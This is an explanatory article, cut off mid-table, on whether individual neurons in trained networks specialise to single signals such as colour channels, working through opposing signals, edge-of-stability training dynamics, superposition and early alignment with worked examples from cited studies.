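# Do individual neurons in trained networks specialise to single signals, such as colour channels?

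## Neurons, colour channels and the claim being tested

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on examples until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph. The function works in layers, each containing many small units called neurons. In a trained image network, some neurons respond to things a person can recognise, such as a curve, a dog's head or a patch of a particular colour. They acquire these roles during training, without an engineer assigning them. Other neurons in the same network respond to several unrelated things.

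Researchers still only partly understand why some neurons specialise and others do not. One conjecture is that conflicts in the training data cause specialisation. A property of the input, or signal, can count in favour of a label in some examples and against it in others, which pushes the network's parameters in opposite directions. According to the conjecture, these opposing pushes make neurons diverge until each one tracks a single signal. Colour is a convenient test case because a digital image already stores it as three separate numbers per pixel, and it is easy to describe how a neuron devoted to one of them would behave.

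### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, b), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output h is the neuron's response, or activation.

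The first layer of an image network takes pixel values as input. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, one for each colour channel. A convolutional network processes these values with filters, which are small sets of weights applied at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights, nine for each colour channel, plus one bias. Because its weights are the same everywhere, one filter counts as one neuron, even though it produces a response at every position.

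Neurons with a one-pixel filter, zero bias and channel values from 0 to 1 can illustrate what "a neuron for red" might mean. Three possible neurons of this kind respond to plain patches of colour as follows.

| Patch (red, green, blue) | Weights (1, 0, 0): red channel only | Weights (1, −1, 0): red minus green | Weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓): brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
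| White (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The neuron that reads only the red channel responds as strongly to white and yellow as it does to red, because white and yellow both contain full red. The neuron that subtracts green looks more like a detector of red things, though it would also respond to magenta (1, 0, 1). Tracking the red channel is therefore different from responding to redness. One can check whether a first-layer neuron tracks the red channel by looking at its weights. Later neurons take the responses of earlier neurons as their inputs, so one has to judge them by what they respond to.

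### Directions: signals that no single neuron carries

A layer with m neurons turns each input into a list of m responses, which is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

A layer can represent a signal along a direction even if no single neuron represents it. Suppose one neuron computes R + G and another computes R − G + 1, where R and G are the red and green values, each between 0 and 1. Neither result is negative, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Half their sum is R + 0.5, so the next layer can recover the red value exactly, although neither neuron responds to red alone.

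*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces the expectation that signals line up with neurons to the activation function. In a layer without one, a designer could transform the activations with any invertible linear map and undo the change in the next layer's weights. The network would behave identically, so its individual coordinates would have no special meaning. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks this equivalence and makes the individual coordinates special. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for such coordinates. It treats their special status as a minimal condition for asking whether neurons match signals, and adds that they often do not.

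### How training changes a neuron

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, over and over:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, also known as the learning rate.

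For a single neuron the gradient has a form worth looking at closely. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, write it out for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and a squared-error loss. For neuron j and n training examples,

gradient for wⱼ = (2aⱼ / n) × Σᵢ rᵢ · gᵢⱼ · xᵢ

Here aⱼ is the weight that the network's output gives to neuron j, and rᵢ is the error on example i, the output minus the correct answer. The gate gᵢⱼ is 1 if example i activates the neuron and 0 otherwise, so a neuron learns only from the examples that activate it. This makes the conjecture somewhat plausible at first, because two neurons that start out activated by slightly different sets of examples receive different updates, and the difference could grow.

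### Two kinds of opposition

The word "opposing" turns up in two literatures with unrelated meanings, and colour is where they collide.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, use it to describe an effect in training. They found small paired groups of training examples that share a strong feature but have different labels, such as images of planes against a bright blue sky and images of other things against the same sky. A step that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other by a similar amount. This follows from the formula above. Suppose two examples have the same input x, one with correct answer 1 and one with correct answer 0, and the network outputs 0.5 for both. The errors are −0.5 and +0.5, so the two contributions to the gradient cancel. If the output drifts up to 0.7, the errors become −0.3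 and +0.7, so the second example contributes more to the gradient and the output moves back towards 0.5.

Opposing signals need not involve colour. Other opposing signals in Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments are wheels and headlights, which cars and trucks share, and, in text, a colon that may come before either "the" or a line break. They also stress that signals oppose one another relative to the network's internal representation and the labels, not in the raw input. Whether redness is an opposing signal therefore depends on the dataset and the network.

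Colour opponency is defined by how a neuron responds to different colours. The idea comes from the physiology of vision. According to Oxford University Press' *Essay 5.1 More About Opponent Processing in Color Vision*, the response of any one type of cone in the eye is ambiguous on its own, so later cells recode the cone outputs as red versus green, blue versus yellow and black versus white. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, applied the definition to artificial networks. They use a neuron's response to a black image as its baseline and class the neuron as colour-opponent if some hues raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below.

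A ReLU neuron can meet this definition if its bias is positive. With weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0.5, it responds 0.5 to black, 1.5 to pure red and 0 to pure green. Without the bias, it responds 0 to both black and green, so it doesn't meet the definition even though its weights still subtract green from red. Harris and colleagues also warn against calling a neuron opponent merely because two opposite hues excite it. Such a neuron may be unable to tell the two hues apart.

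Either kind of opposition can occur without the other. If every red fruit in a dataset were an apple and every green one a pear, colour would give the network no opposing signals, but a neuron computing red minus green would still be very useful. Finding colour-opponent neurons in a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that opposing signals produced them.

### The conjecture in three parts

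Loosely stated, the conjecture is that opposing signals make neurons specialise. It combines three claims, each of which could be false while another is true.

1. Differentiation: opposing gradients cause the neurons in a layer to come to respond to different things.
2. Exclusive specialisation: each neuron ends up responding to exactly one signal and to no other.
3. Nameable signals: the signals in question are ones a person would name, such as "red channel".

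Differentiation is a claim about causes, so showing that a trained network's neurons differ is not enough to establish it. They start from different random weights and would differ anyway. Exclusive specialisation is a much stronger claim. If one neuron responds to red and to wheels while its neighbour responds to green and to fur, the two have differentiated without either specialising. A neuron could also respond to only one signal and still be impossible to label, for instance by tracking 0.7R − 0.2G − 0.5B, a single colour axis that no language has a word for.

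The phrase "one signal" is also imprecise. Rosenfeld and Risteski decline to define a feature exactly, and Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without committing to one. Whether a neuron that responds to red and orange has one signal or two depends on whether the researcher counts the two colours as separate features.

Rosenfeld and Risteski do not propose the conjecture themselves. They come closest in a footnote, which says that a "sky = plane" subnetwork is shorthand for stronger connections between parts of the output and neurons with large activations for sky-coloured inputs. In their main experiments, they track losses, the size of internal features and the curvature of the loss, but not individual neurons.

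Kwag and colleagues studied neurons in a deliberately tiny setting, with 208 points in two dimensions and 50 neurons. They moved eight points of one class far out in a shared direction. By the end of training, two neurons fired on 88% and 75% of those outliers and on at most 1.5% of the other points. Both were highly selective, but one had been so from the start. More importantly, the eight points had the same label and pulled the network in the same direction. The result suggests that a neuron can come to specialise in examples that agree, but it doesn't show what happens when examples disagree.

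### What else could happen to an opposing signal

The network might stop using an opposing signal. Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a plain sky-coloured block through ResNet-18, a standard image network, at successive stages of training. The internal response to the block grew quickly at first, then slowly shrank as the network came to rely on other signals. If such suppression goes far enough, no neuron will respond noticeably to the opposing signal.

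A signal might instead be spread over many neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They tested the group by ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero and measuring how far the model's predictions move. Throughout the test, they switched off the other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are active almost everywhere. On their scale, where 0 means no change, the predictions moved by 0.06 with all six neurons in place and by 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any one of them left the figure between 0.06 and 0.07, so no single neuron was essential. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

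For colour, a combination such as red minus green is a plausible alternative to separate channels. Harris and colleagues report that deep networks with a very narrow second layer learn a simple code of this kind in that layer, with colour channels opposing each other. These neurons may well have differentiated, and each may carry a single signal, but that signal is a contrast between channels rather than one channel such as red.

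Finally, the signal might share a neuron with unrelated signals. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, or mixed. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving those features overlapping directions. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can be mixed without superposition.

A single network can show more than one of these outcomes. It could use a colour signal heavily early in training and suppress it later, or subtract one colour channel from another in one layer and combine the result with texture in the next.

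### Why it matters for explaining networks

People who try to work out what a network is doing, often in order to oversee AI systems, need parts to explain. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already there. Elhage and colleagues open their paper by saying it would be very convenient if each neuron in an image classifier fired only for one visual feature, and their first example is the colour red. If that were true, one could label the neurons one at a time and use the labels to understand how the network works. But when a neuron responds to several features, a label based on its strongest responses can be badly misleading.

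Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong parts to study and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Recent work has reopened the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly a language model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and that neurons did as well as autoencoder features. Shilov and colleagues searched far more widely and found groups of at most 128 neurons that explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts they tested, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

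Both studies test whether a few neurons in a language model are enough for a task, not whether each of those neurons does only one thing. How much a single neuron matters also varies between functions within the same model. The six neurons that handle "an" still work if any one is removed, but in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, Shilov and colleagues found one neuron whose removal alone moved the predictions from 0.05 to 7.37.

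## What opposing signals do during training

The conjecture borrows its central idea from research on why training is unstable. Under gradient descent, the loss usually falls over the long run but spikes along the way. Rosenfeld and Risteski traced the spikes to small groups of training examples that push the network's weights in opposing directions. In their main experiments, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as plane, automobile, frog and truck. They mostly used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set, so the spikes in those runs could not come from a step that drew an unusual handful of images.

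### Finding the groups

To find opposing signals, Rosenfeld and Risteski compared the loss on each training image before and after a given update, then picked the images whose loss rose most and those whose loss fell most. These images often share an obvious feature but have different labels, and mostly the same ones are selected at the next step. When the selection mixed several features, the researchers separated the images by eye. They kept twenty images per group, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

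Sorting images by eye can be biased by what the sorter hopes to find. Partly for this reason, the paper includes the unsorted selections for three architectures and several random starting points. The groups also had much larger gradients and curvature than randomly chosen training images.

A poster by Rosenfeld and Risteski shows four pairs of groups from one run, each in the stretch of training where it dominated:

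| Steps shown | Shared feature | Conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | Background colour, such as sky | Plane and other classes |
| 110–170 | A lot of red | Automobile and other classes |
| 2,750–2,810 | Wheels and headlights | Automobile and truck |
| 3,080–3,140 | Grass texture | Frog and other classes |

The first two of the four features are colours. The other runs followed a similar order, with raw colours early and textures later. If opposing signals do separate neurons by colour, the separation is most likely to appear in the early training steps.

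### An uneven balance

Suppose a training set contains 100 images with a blue-sky background, 70 of planes and 30 of other things. Early in training, the network can detect sky but can't yet tell a plane from a bird, so it gives all 100 images the same probability p of being a plane. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to the plane logit is p − 1 for each plane image and p for each of the others.

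| Predicted probability of "plane" | Total pull of 70 planes | Total pull of 30 others | Net | Loss per plane | Loss per other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −35 | +15 | −20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | −21 | +21 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | −7 | +27 | +20 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

At a shared prediction of 0.7, the pulls from planes and non-planes cancel and the prediction stops moving. Each non-plane pulls with a strength of 0.7 and each plane with only 0.3, but the totals are equal because there are more planes. If a step overshoots to 0.9, each non-plane pulls nine times as hard as each plane, and the next step lowers the prediction.

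These changes barely affect the overall loss. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the loss on the non-planes nearly doubles, but the average over all 100 images rises by only 0.15. In a training set of 10,000 images where the loss on the other 9,900 stays the same, the average rises by 0.0015.

The same arithmetic applies to individual neurons. Suppose all 100 sky images activate a neuron in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons. At the balance point, their combined contribution to its gradient is proportional to 21 × (average non-plane image − average plane image). The sky appears in both averages, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the two groups. Away from the balance point, the sky doesn't cancel, and it moves every such neuron's input weights along the same line, in a direction that depends on the sign of the neuron's output weight. That could separate the neurons into two sets,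 but it gives no obvious reason for each neuron to specialise in a different signal.

### Why the balance breaks

Gradient descent can overshoot a balance point because it moves in steps of finite size. For a single weight w with loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, the gradient is λw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ = 1.5, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step crosses zero but lands closer to it. Once λ exceeds 2/η, each step lands further from zero than the last. At ηλ = 2.2, for example, the multiplier is −1.2.

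A network has many weights, so the second derivatives of its loss form a matrix called the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction. During training the sharpness tends to climb until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021. In the single-weight example, a curvature above 2/η would make the weight diverge, but in a network the growing oscillation tends to move the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness.

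In Rosenfeld and Risteski's account, sky covers many pixels and produces large activations, so a small change in how the network uses it moves the output for every sky image. The loss on these images therefore forms a narrow valley, with the loss on planes rising on one side and the loss on non-planes rising on the other. As training amplifies helpful signals, it also amplifies the sky response, which narrows the valley until the training steps overshoot. One step makes the network label nearly every sky image a plane, and the next undoes this. The losses on the two groups swing in opposite directions, further each time, until the overall loss spikes. Then either the network relies less on the sky or the weights jump to a different region.

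The oscillation extends beyond the extreme groups. At any given step, the loss rises on roughly half of all training images, though usually only slightly. The pattern also appears in ordinary training on small random batches, where the paired losses move in opposite directions but less regularly.

Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability. Their main evidence from real images is that the overall loss spikes at the same time as the group losses.

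### The network learns to lean on colour less

Rosenfeld and Risteski followed one signal through training by showing ResNet-18 a plain sky-coloured block. The network's scores for the block settled quickly, and then around steps 27 to 30 its predicted class flipped back and forth, mostly in and out of "plane". Its internal response to the block later declined, which fits the valley picture, where oscillation ends with the network giving the sky less weight. Rosenfeld and Risteski repeated the test with red, green, white and black blocks. In VGG-11, a second architecture, the response to such inputs also rose sharply and then declined, though by less.

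Training VGG-11 at two learning rates gives better evidence that oscillation is responsible. One run used an ordinary rate, and the other used a very small one, which kept the network from oscillating. The two runs matched until the ordinary one reached the edge of stability. After that, the network's response to the blocks shrank in the ordinary run and kept growing in the other. The uneven balance explains this difference. Whenever the network relies too heavily on a colour, the group this harms produces a larger gradient than the group it helps.

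Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found the same tendency on a larger range of tasks. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour indicates the correct digit in 97.5% of training images and a wrong one in the rest. A network relying on colour alone would settle at giving the digit indicated by the colour a probability of 0.975, where each exception pushes that probability down 39 times as hard as each ordinary image pushes it up. Larger learning rates made networks more accurate on test images in which colour no longer predicted the digit. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit largely to the network's highly confident mistakes on the exceptions.

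They also scored how much more each neuron in the last hidden layer responds to one class than to the rest, then averaged the scores. In a task where a bright digit distracts from a dim one, larger learning rates raised this average. On average, then, neurons became more selective for the correct digit as the network relied less on the misleading one. This is some support for a link between larger learning rates and selective neurons. But a neuron can prefer the digit 3 by responding to a mixture of curves, gaps and strokes, so a preference for one class doesn't imply a response to one signal.

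### A model in which the signal disappears

Rosenfeld and Risteski also analysed a network simple enough to solve on paper. It has two layers and no ReLU:

f = c (b · x + b₀ x₀)

Here x holds the ordinary inputs, x₀ is the opposing signal, b and b₀ are first-layer weights, and c is a single output weight. In their version x₀ is a long list of numbers, but one number is enough to show the idea. It equals zero on most examples. On a small fraction q it is +s or −s, equally often. The correct answer is

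y = β · x + |x₀|

so the outliers need an extra s whichever sign the signal has. A linear network can't provide it. If it adds something when x₀ is positive, it must subtract the same amount when x₀ is negative. Averaged over the data, the loss works out as

½ ‖cb − β‖² + ½ V (c² b₀² + 1), with V = q s²

The first term vanishes when the network has learned the ordinary signal, that is, when cb = β. The second is smallest when b₀ = 0. So at the optimum the network completely ignores the opposing signal, and the remaining loss is V/2.

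This part of the theory bears most directly on the conjecture. It predicts that training suppresses the opposing signal, so no neuron responds to it or specialises in it. However, the prediction depends on leaving out the ReLU. A pair of ReLU neurons, one responding to each sign, could compute |x₀| exactly, and a network with such a pair would benefit from keeping the signal. So the model shows how training can remove an opposing signal that the network can't use, but not whether training would build the pair if the network had ReLUs.

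The two theorems describe how training approaches the optimum. If the opposing signal is strong enough, b₀ first decays exponentially, and the sharpness falls with it. Then c grows as the network fits the ordinary signal. The curvature of the loss with respect to b₀ is Vc², so it grows too, eventually reaching at least ⅝ V‖β‖. The loss therefore becomes more sensitive to changes in how the network uses the opposing signal, even though the network has almost stopped using it.

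Each gradient step multiplies b₀ by 1 − ηVc². With V = 10 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0 when c² = 1, so the signal vanishes in one step. Once c² has grown to 2.2, the multiplier is −1.2, so any remaining trace of the signal changes sign at every step and grows 38-fold in twenty steps. Rosenfeld and Risteski proved the decay and the sharpening, and confirmed the oscillation by simulation.

### What the measurements say about neurons

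Rosenfeld and Risteski measured the network's internal response with the feature norm and did not track individual neurons. The feature norm is the length of the vector of activations that an input produces, so it combines all the neurons into one number. A norm of 15 could come from one neuron responding at 15 or from a hundred neurons responding at 1.5 each. A rise and fall in the norm for a red block therefore doesn't show whether a few red-preferring neurons appeared and disappeared or the whole layer shifted slightly.

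Another of their findings looks more relevant to colour. They split the steepest direction of the loss by layer and found that, after the first few steps, nearly all of it lay in ResNet-18's first convolutional layer. VGG-11 developed the same pattern more slowly. The weights to which the loss is most sensitive therefore include those that take the colour channels as input.

This shows where the instability is, but not how it is distributed across the filters. All of them might shift slightly towards blue and back, or a few might swing widely while the rest stay still, which would fit the conjecture much better. A single figure for the layer is compatible with both, so telling them apart would require recording each filter's weights and responses from step to step.

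### Which examples gain at the edge

Kwag and colleagues asked which examples benefit when training reaches the edge of stability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and trucks, using a squared-error loss. They tracked four groups of 50 images within the training set.

To isolate the effect of the edge, they trained a network until its sharpness first reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then continued training two copies of it. They kept the learning rate the same in one copy, which stayed at the edge, and halved it in the other. Halving it doubled the threshold to 4/η, so the second copy was well inside the stable region until its sharpness rose to the new threshold. Because the copies started with the same weights, the change in learning rate must account for any later difference between them. To avoid penalising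 the slower copy, they compared the two at equal values of learning rate multiplied by number of steps.

| Group | Contents | Alignment with steepest direction | Loss falls faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Typical images, correct labels | 0.02 | Away from the edge |
| Boundary points | Images whose near neighbours have mixed labels | 0.09 | Away from the edge |
| Input-outliers | Typical images shifted far from the other class, correct labels | 0.68 | At the edge |
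| Output-outliers | Typical images, wrong labels | 0.47 | At the edge |

The alignment figure is the squared cosine of the angle between a group's gradient and the steepest direction. It equals 1 if they are parallel and 0 if perpendicular. The figures are medians from the period shortly after training reached the edge. Groups whose gradients lie along the steepest direction gained from staying at the edge, and the others lost.

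Kwag and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the input-outliers' alignment mattered or only their distance from typical images. They had created the outliers by shifting images along the line between the average automobile and the average truck. In the control, they shifted each image equally far but in its own random direction. The group's squared gradient along the steepest direction fell by a factor of about ten, and its advantage at the edge largely disappeared. To produce the original effect, examples have to be unusual in the same way, so that their gradients add up.

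A group also needs a lasting gradient to keep its advantage. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, the input-outliers' gradients faded once the network classified those examples confidently. The output-outliers then had the advantage, because their wrong labels kept their errors large.

These results complicate the claim that opposing signals cause the edge of stability. The input-outliers aligned most closely with the steepest direction, and all of them were correctly labelled, so a group can dominate that direction without any conflict over labels. To do so, it seems to need a large, lasting gradient shared across its examples. Opposing signals can produce such a gradient because neither group's signal can fully override the other's, but it can apparently arise in other ways too.

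The inliers and the output-outliers are the closest thing to an opposing pair in this experiment. Kwag and colleagues drew both from the same pool of typical images and gave the output-outliers the wrong labels. Staying at the edge sped up learning on the mislabelled images and slowed it on the correctly labelled ones, much as one would expect if the disadvantaged side pulls harder. However, they did not follow individual neurons. The advantage for input-outliers persisted with two or three classes of a different image collection but disappeared with five or ten. In a small ResNet, the output-outliers benefited most.

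### Neurons that rarely fire

Kwag and colleagues did look at neurons in their toy experiment, the one with eight outliers in a shared direction. Their analysis explains why a neuron might come to respond to such a group. Call the shared direction u and the distance D. With the symbols used earlier for the gradient of one neuron, the part of it that comes from the shift is

(2aⱼD / n) × (Σᵢ rᵢ gᵢⱼ) · u

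with the sum running over the eight outliers. If they all activate the neuron and have errors of the same sign and size r, the sum is 8r. With D = 2, the bracket and the distance together give 16r. Eight shifts in random directions would give a combined pull of only about √8 × 2 × r, or 5.7r, and it would point nowhere in particular.

The experiment supported this. When training reached the edge of stability, the network had fitted the eight outliers to an error of about 0.0001, lower than its error on the remaining points. The group's gradient on the two selective neurons lay almost exactly along u. When the researchers shifted the eight points in random directions instead, the error on them stayed above 0.03. Some neurons still fired rarely and responded to a few of the shifted points, but none combined selective firing, a shared gradient and a good fit.

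The neuron that was not selective from the start became selective shortly before training reached the edge. The strong oscillations in the group's loss came afterwards, so in this case, at least, oscillation can't have produced the selectivity.

Both neurons fired on only 3–4% of the points and had weights about twice as large as the median neuron's. Kwag and colleagues connect this to neural shattering, which *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) described in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 points in ten dimensions, with noise added to the correct answers. With a large step size, gradient descent settled at the edge of stability and each neuron fired on at most 10% of the points. The network had memorised the noise, and its error against the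 noise-free answers was 1.105, about the same as the variance of the noise. A second run used a much smaller step size and added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All the neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Large steps allow rarely active neurons because how much a neuron adds to the sharpness depends on how often it fires. Liang and colleagues proved that stable training limits a weighted sum of the neurons' weight magnitudes. Each neuron's weighting includes the square of the fraction of examples on which it fires. This factor is 0.25 for a neuron that fires on half the data and 0.0025 for one that fires on 5%. Other things being equal, the second neuron can have weights a hundred times as large and add the same amount to the sum. A network can therefore stay within this limit with large weights if each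 neuron rarely fires.

How much shattering occurs depends on the shape of the data. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network on two 50-dimensional datasets. When the points were spread evenly over a sphere, most neurons fired on less than 10% of them, because a flat boundary can easily cut a few points off a sphere. When the points lay on 20 lines, many neurons fired on 10–40% and the network resisted the noise. Real images seem to behave more like the lines. A network trained on handwritten digits took far longer to begin memorising than one trained on random inputs. If photographs have similar structure, shattering should be weaker in an image network than in the theory's worst case.

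Step size can also determine whether a neuron learns a threshold. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) proved that, in simplified two-layer models, training fails to produce neurons with a non-zero bias if the step size is below a critical value. Such a bias lets a neuron stay off until its input passes a threshold, so that it responds only to a strong red, for example. Large steps may therefore matter for how sharply a colour neuron is tuned, though a threshold alone doesn't confine a neuron to one colour.

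Shattering does differentiate neurons, but by which examples they respond to. A neuron that fires on 5% of randomly placed points responds to a region of the data, and the points in that region needn't share anything a person could name. Kwag and colleagues distinguish their result from shattering on similar grounds. In shattering, many neurons each memorise about one point, whereas their two neurons served a whole group with something in common.

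Their eight points all had the same label, though. If four had errors of +r and four had errors of −r, the formula's sum would be zero, and so would the pull along u that, in their analysis, draws a neuron towards the group. The network could still fit both halves if some neurons fired on only one half, as shattered neurons do when they fit noisy answers at neighbouring points. But those neurons would have to separate the halves by some other feature, since both halves share the direction u. Kwag and colleagues varied the direction of the shift but not the labels within the group, so a direct test of the conjecture would also have to vary the labels.

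## When training should give a neuron one signal

Rosenfeld and Risteski's linear network ended up ignoring its opposing signal, because nothing it could compute from that signal would help. ReLU neurons have another option. Suppose a signal s takes positive and negative values equally often, and the correct answer is its size, |s|. A linear unit would again do best to drop the signal, because examples with positive and negative s push its weight in opposite directions. Two ReLU neurons, on the other hand, fit the answer exactly:

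|s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s)

At s = 2 the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, and at s = −2 they swap. Each neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, so the opposing updates now apply to different weights.

This is the most convincing form of the conjecture, but it requires the conflicting examples to lie on opposite sides of zero. Images of planes and birds in the sky don't, because both contain a lot of sky, so a neuron that responds to sky responds to both.

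Two neurons can also differentiate without each responding to only one signal. Suppose s is either −1 or 1, a second signal t is between 0 and 0.5, and the correct answer is |s| + t. The neurons max(0, s + t) and max(0, −s + t) add up to exactly this answer. Each fires for only one sign of s, but both also respond to t.

### Early alignment

Showing that such a pair would be useful doesn't show that training produces it. Theory gives its clearest answer for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and very small starting weights. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for neuron j is 2aⱼ/n times the sum of rᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate it. While all the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost zero for every example, so the error rᵢ is roughly −yᵢ, where yᵢ is the correct answer. A gradient step therefore moves the neuron's weights along

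aⱼ × (sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate neuron j)

No other neuron appears in this expression, so at this stage each neuron moves independently. If its output weight aⱼ is positive, it moves towards the positively labelled examples that activate it and away from the negatively labelled ones. If aⱼ is negative, it does the reverse.

A neuron's weight vector changes direction long before it grows. The training steps are tiny because aⱼ is tiny, but the weights are tiny too, so the steps can completely change their direction while the neuron is still too weak to affect the output. If the starting weights are smaller, they take longer to grow, but their direction changes in about the same time.

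In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) proved that, with infinitesimally small starting weights and steps, neurons settle into a limited set of directions that depends on the training data and not on the number of neurons. Later papers call this first phase of training early alignment. In one simulation, they trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, and it usually joined the points with straight lines. With larger starting weights, the same network produced a more complicated curve.

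For the |s| task, early alignment does produce the pair, with one neuron for each sign of s. Only positive values of s activate a neuron whose input weight starts positive. If its output weight is also positive, training on those examples makes the input weight more positive. An input weight that starts negative becomes more negative in the same way, so each neuron responds to the sign of s that matches its starting input weight.

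### Two colours

Suppose each input has two numbers, red and blue. The dataset contains one pure red example, (1, 0), labelled +1, and one pure blue example, (0, 1), labelled −1. A neuron with a positive output weight starts with input weights (0.3, 0.2), in some tiny unit.

| Stage | Weights (red, blue) | Examples that activate it | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.2) | Both | (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1) |
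| Blue weight reaches zero | (0.5, 0) | Red | (1, 0) |
| Later | (1, 0) and growing | Red | (1, 0) |

The blue example lowers the blue weight until the example no longer activates the neuron and so stops influencing it. Only the red weight then grows, and the neuron responds only to the red channel. A neuron with a negative output weight goes through the same steps with the colours swapped, and ends up responding only to blue. Each neuron therefore specialises in a single signal that a person could name.

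Specialisation to a single signal disappears if the data change slightly so that the examples overlap, with a reddish one at (1, 0.5) labelled +1 and a bluish one at (0.5, 1) labelled −1.

| Stage | Weights (red, blue) | Examples that activate it | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.2) | Both | (1, 0.5) − (0.5, 1) = (0.5, −0.5) |
| Bluish example reaches the threshold | (1, −0.5) | Reddish, and bluish on and off | (0.6, −0.3) on average |
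| Later | (2, −1) and growing | The same | (0.6, −0.3) on average |

At the start, the bluish example gives the neuron a total of 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.35, so it activates the neuron. The push raises the red weight and lowers the blue one by equal amounts until the total reaches zero, at (1, −0.5). If the weights go any further, the bluish example drops out, leaving a push along (1, 0.5) that raises the total and brings it back. Once it is back, the push along (0.5, −0.5) lowers the total again. The neuron is stuck at the threshold, with the bluish example active 80% of the time:

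0.8 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0.2 × (1, 0.5) = (0.6, −0.3)

This average lies along (1, −0.5), so the weights grow but their direction stops changing. The neuron computes red minus half of blue. It needs both channels to respond to the reddish example and not to the bluish one.

In both cases, a neuron with a positive output weight reaches this end point only if the red or reddish example activates it at the start. With random starting weights, that happens half the time. The other neurons end up inactive on both examples and stop learning.

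Whether a neuron learns a single colour channel or a contrast between channels can depend on how much the channels overlap, even when the labels conflict in the same way. Channels overlap heavily in real photographs, which favours the contrast.

### Adding an opposing signal

Rosenfeld and Risteski use "opposing signal" to mean a strong feature that differently labelled examples share. Neither colour example contains one, but the same calculation can include one. Suppose there are 70 images of planes and 30 of birds, all against a blue sky, and each image is described by three numbers, for sky, engine and beak. Planes are (3, 1, 0) with label +1, and birds are (3, 0, 1) with label −1.

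If the sky number were zero, this would be the pure-colour case again, and each surviving neuron would read either engine or beak. With the sky included, the push on a neuron with a positive output weight that both groups activate is

70 × (3, 1, 0) − 30 × (3, 0, 1) = (120, 70, −30)

Moving in this direction keeps both groups active, so the weights settle in the ratio 1 : 0.58 : −0.25. The neuron fires on every image, mostly because of the sky.

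Neurons with a negative output weight move the opposite way. Many stop activating altogether, and the rest settle at the threshold where planes no longer activate them, as in the overlapping colour case. Their weights are in the ratio 0.3 : −0.9 : 1. They respond to birds but not to planes, because the engine's contribution cancels the sky's in a plane image.

| | Neurons with positive output weight | Neurons with negative output weight |
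|---|---|---|
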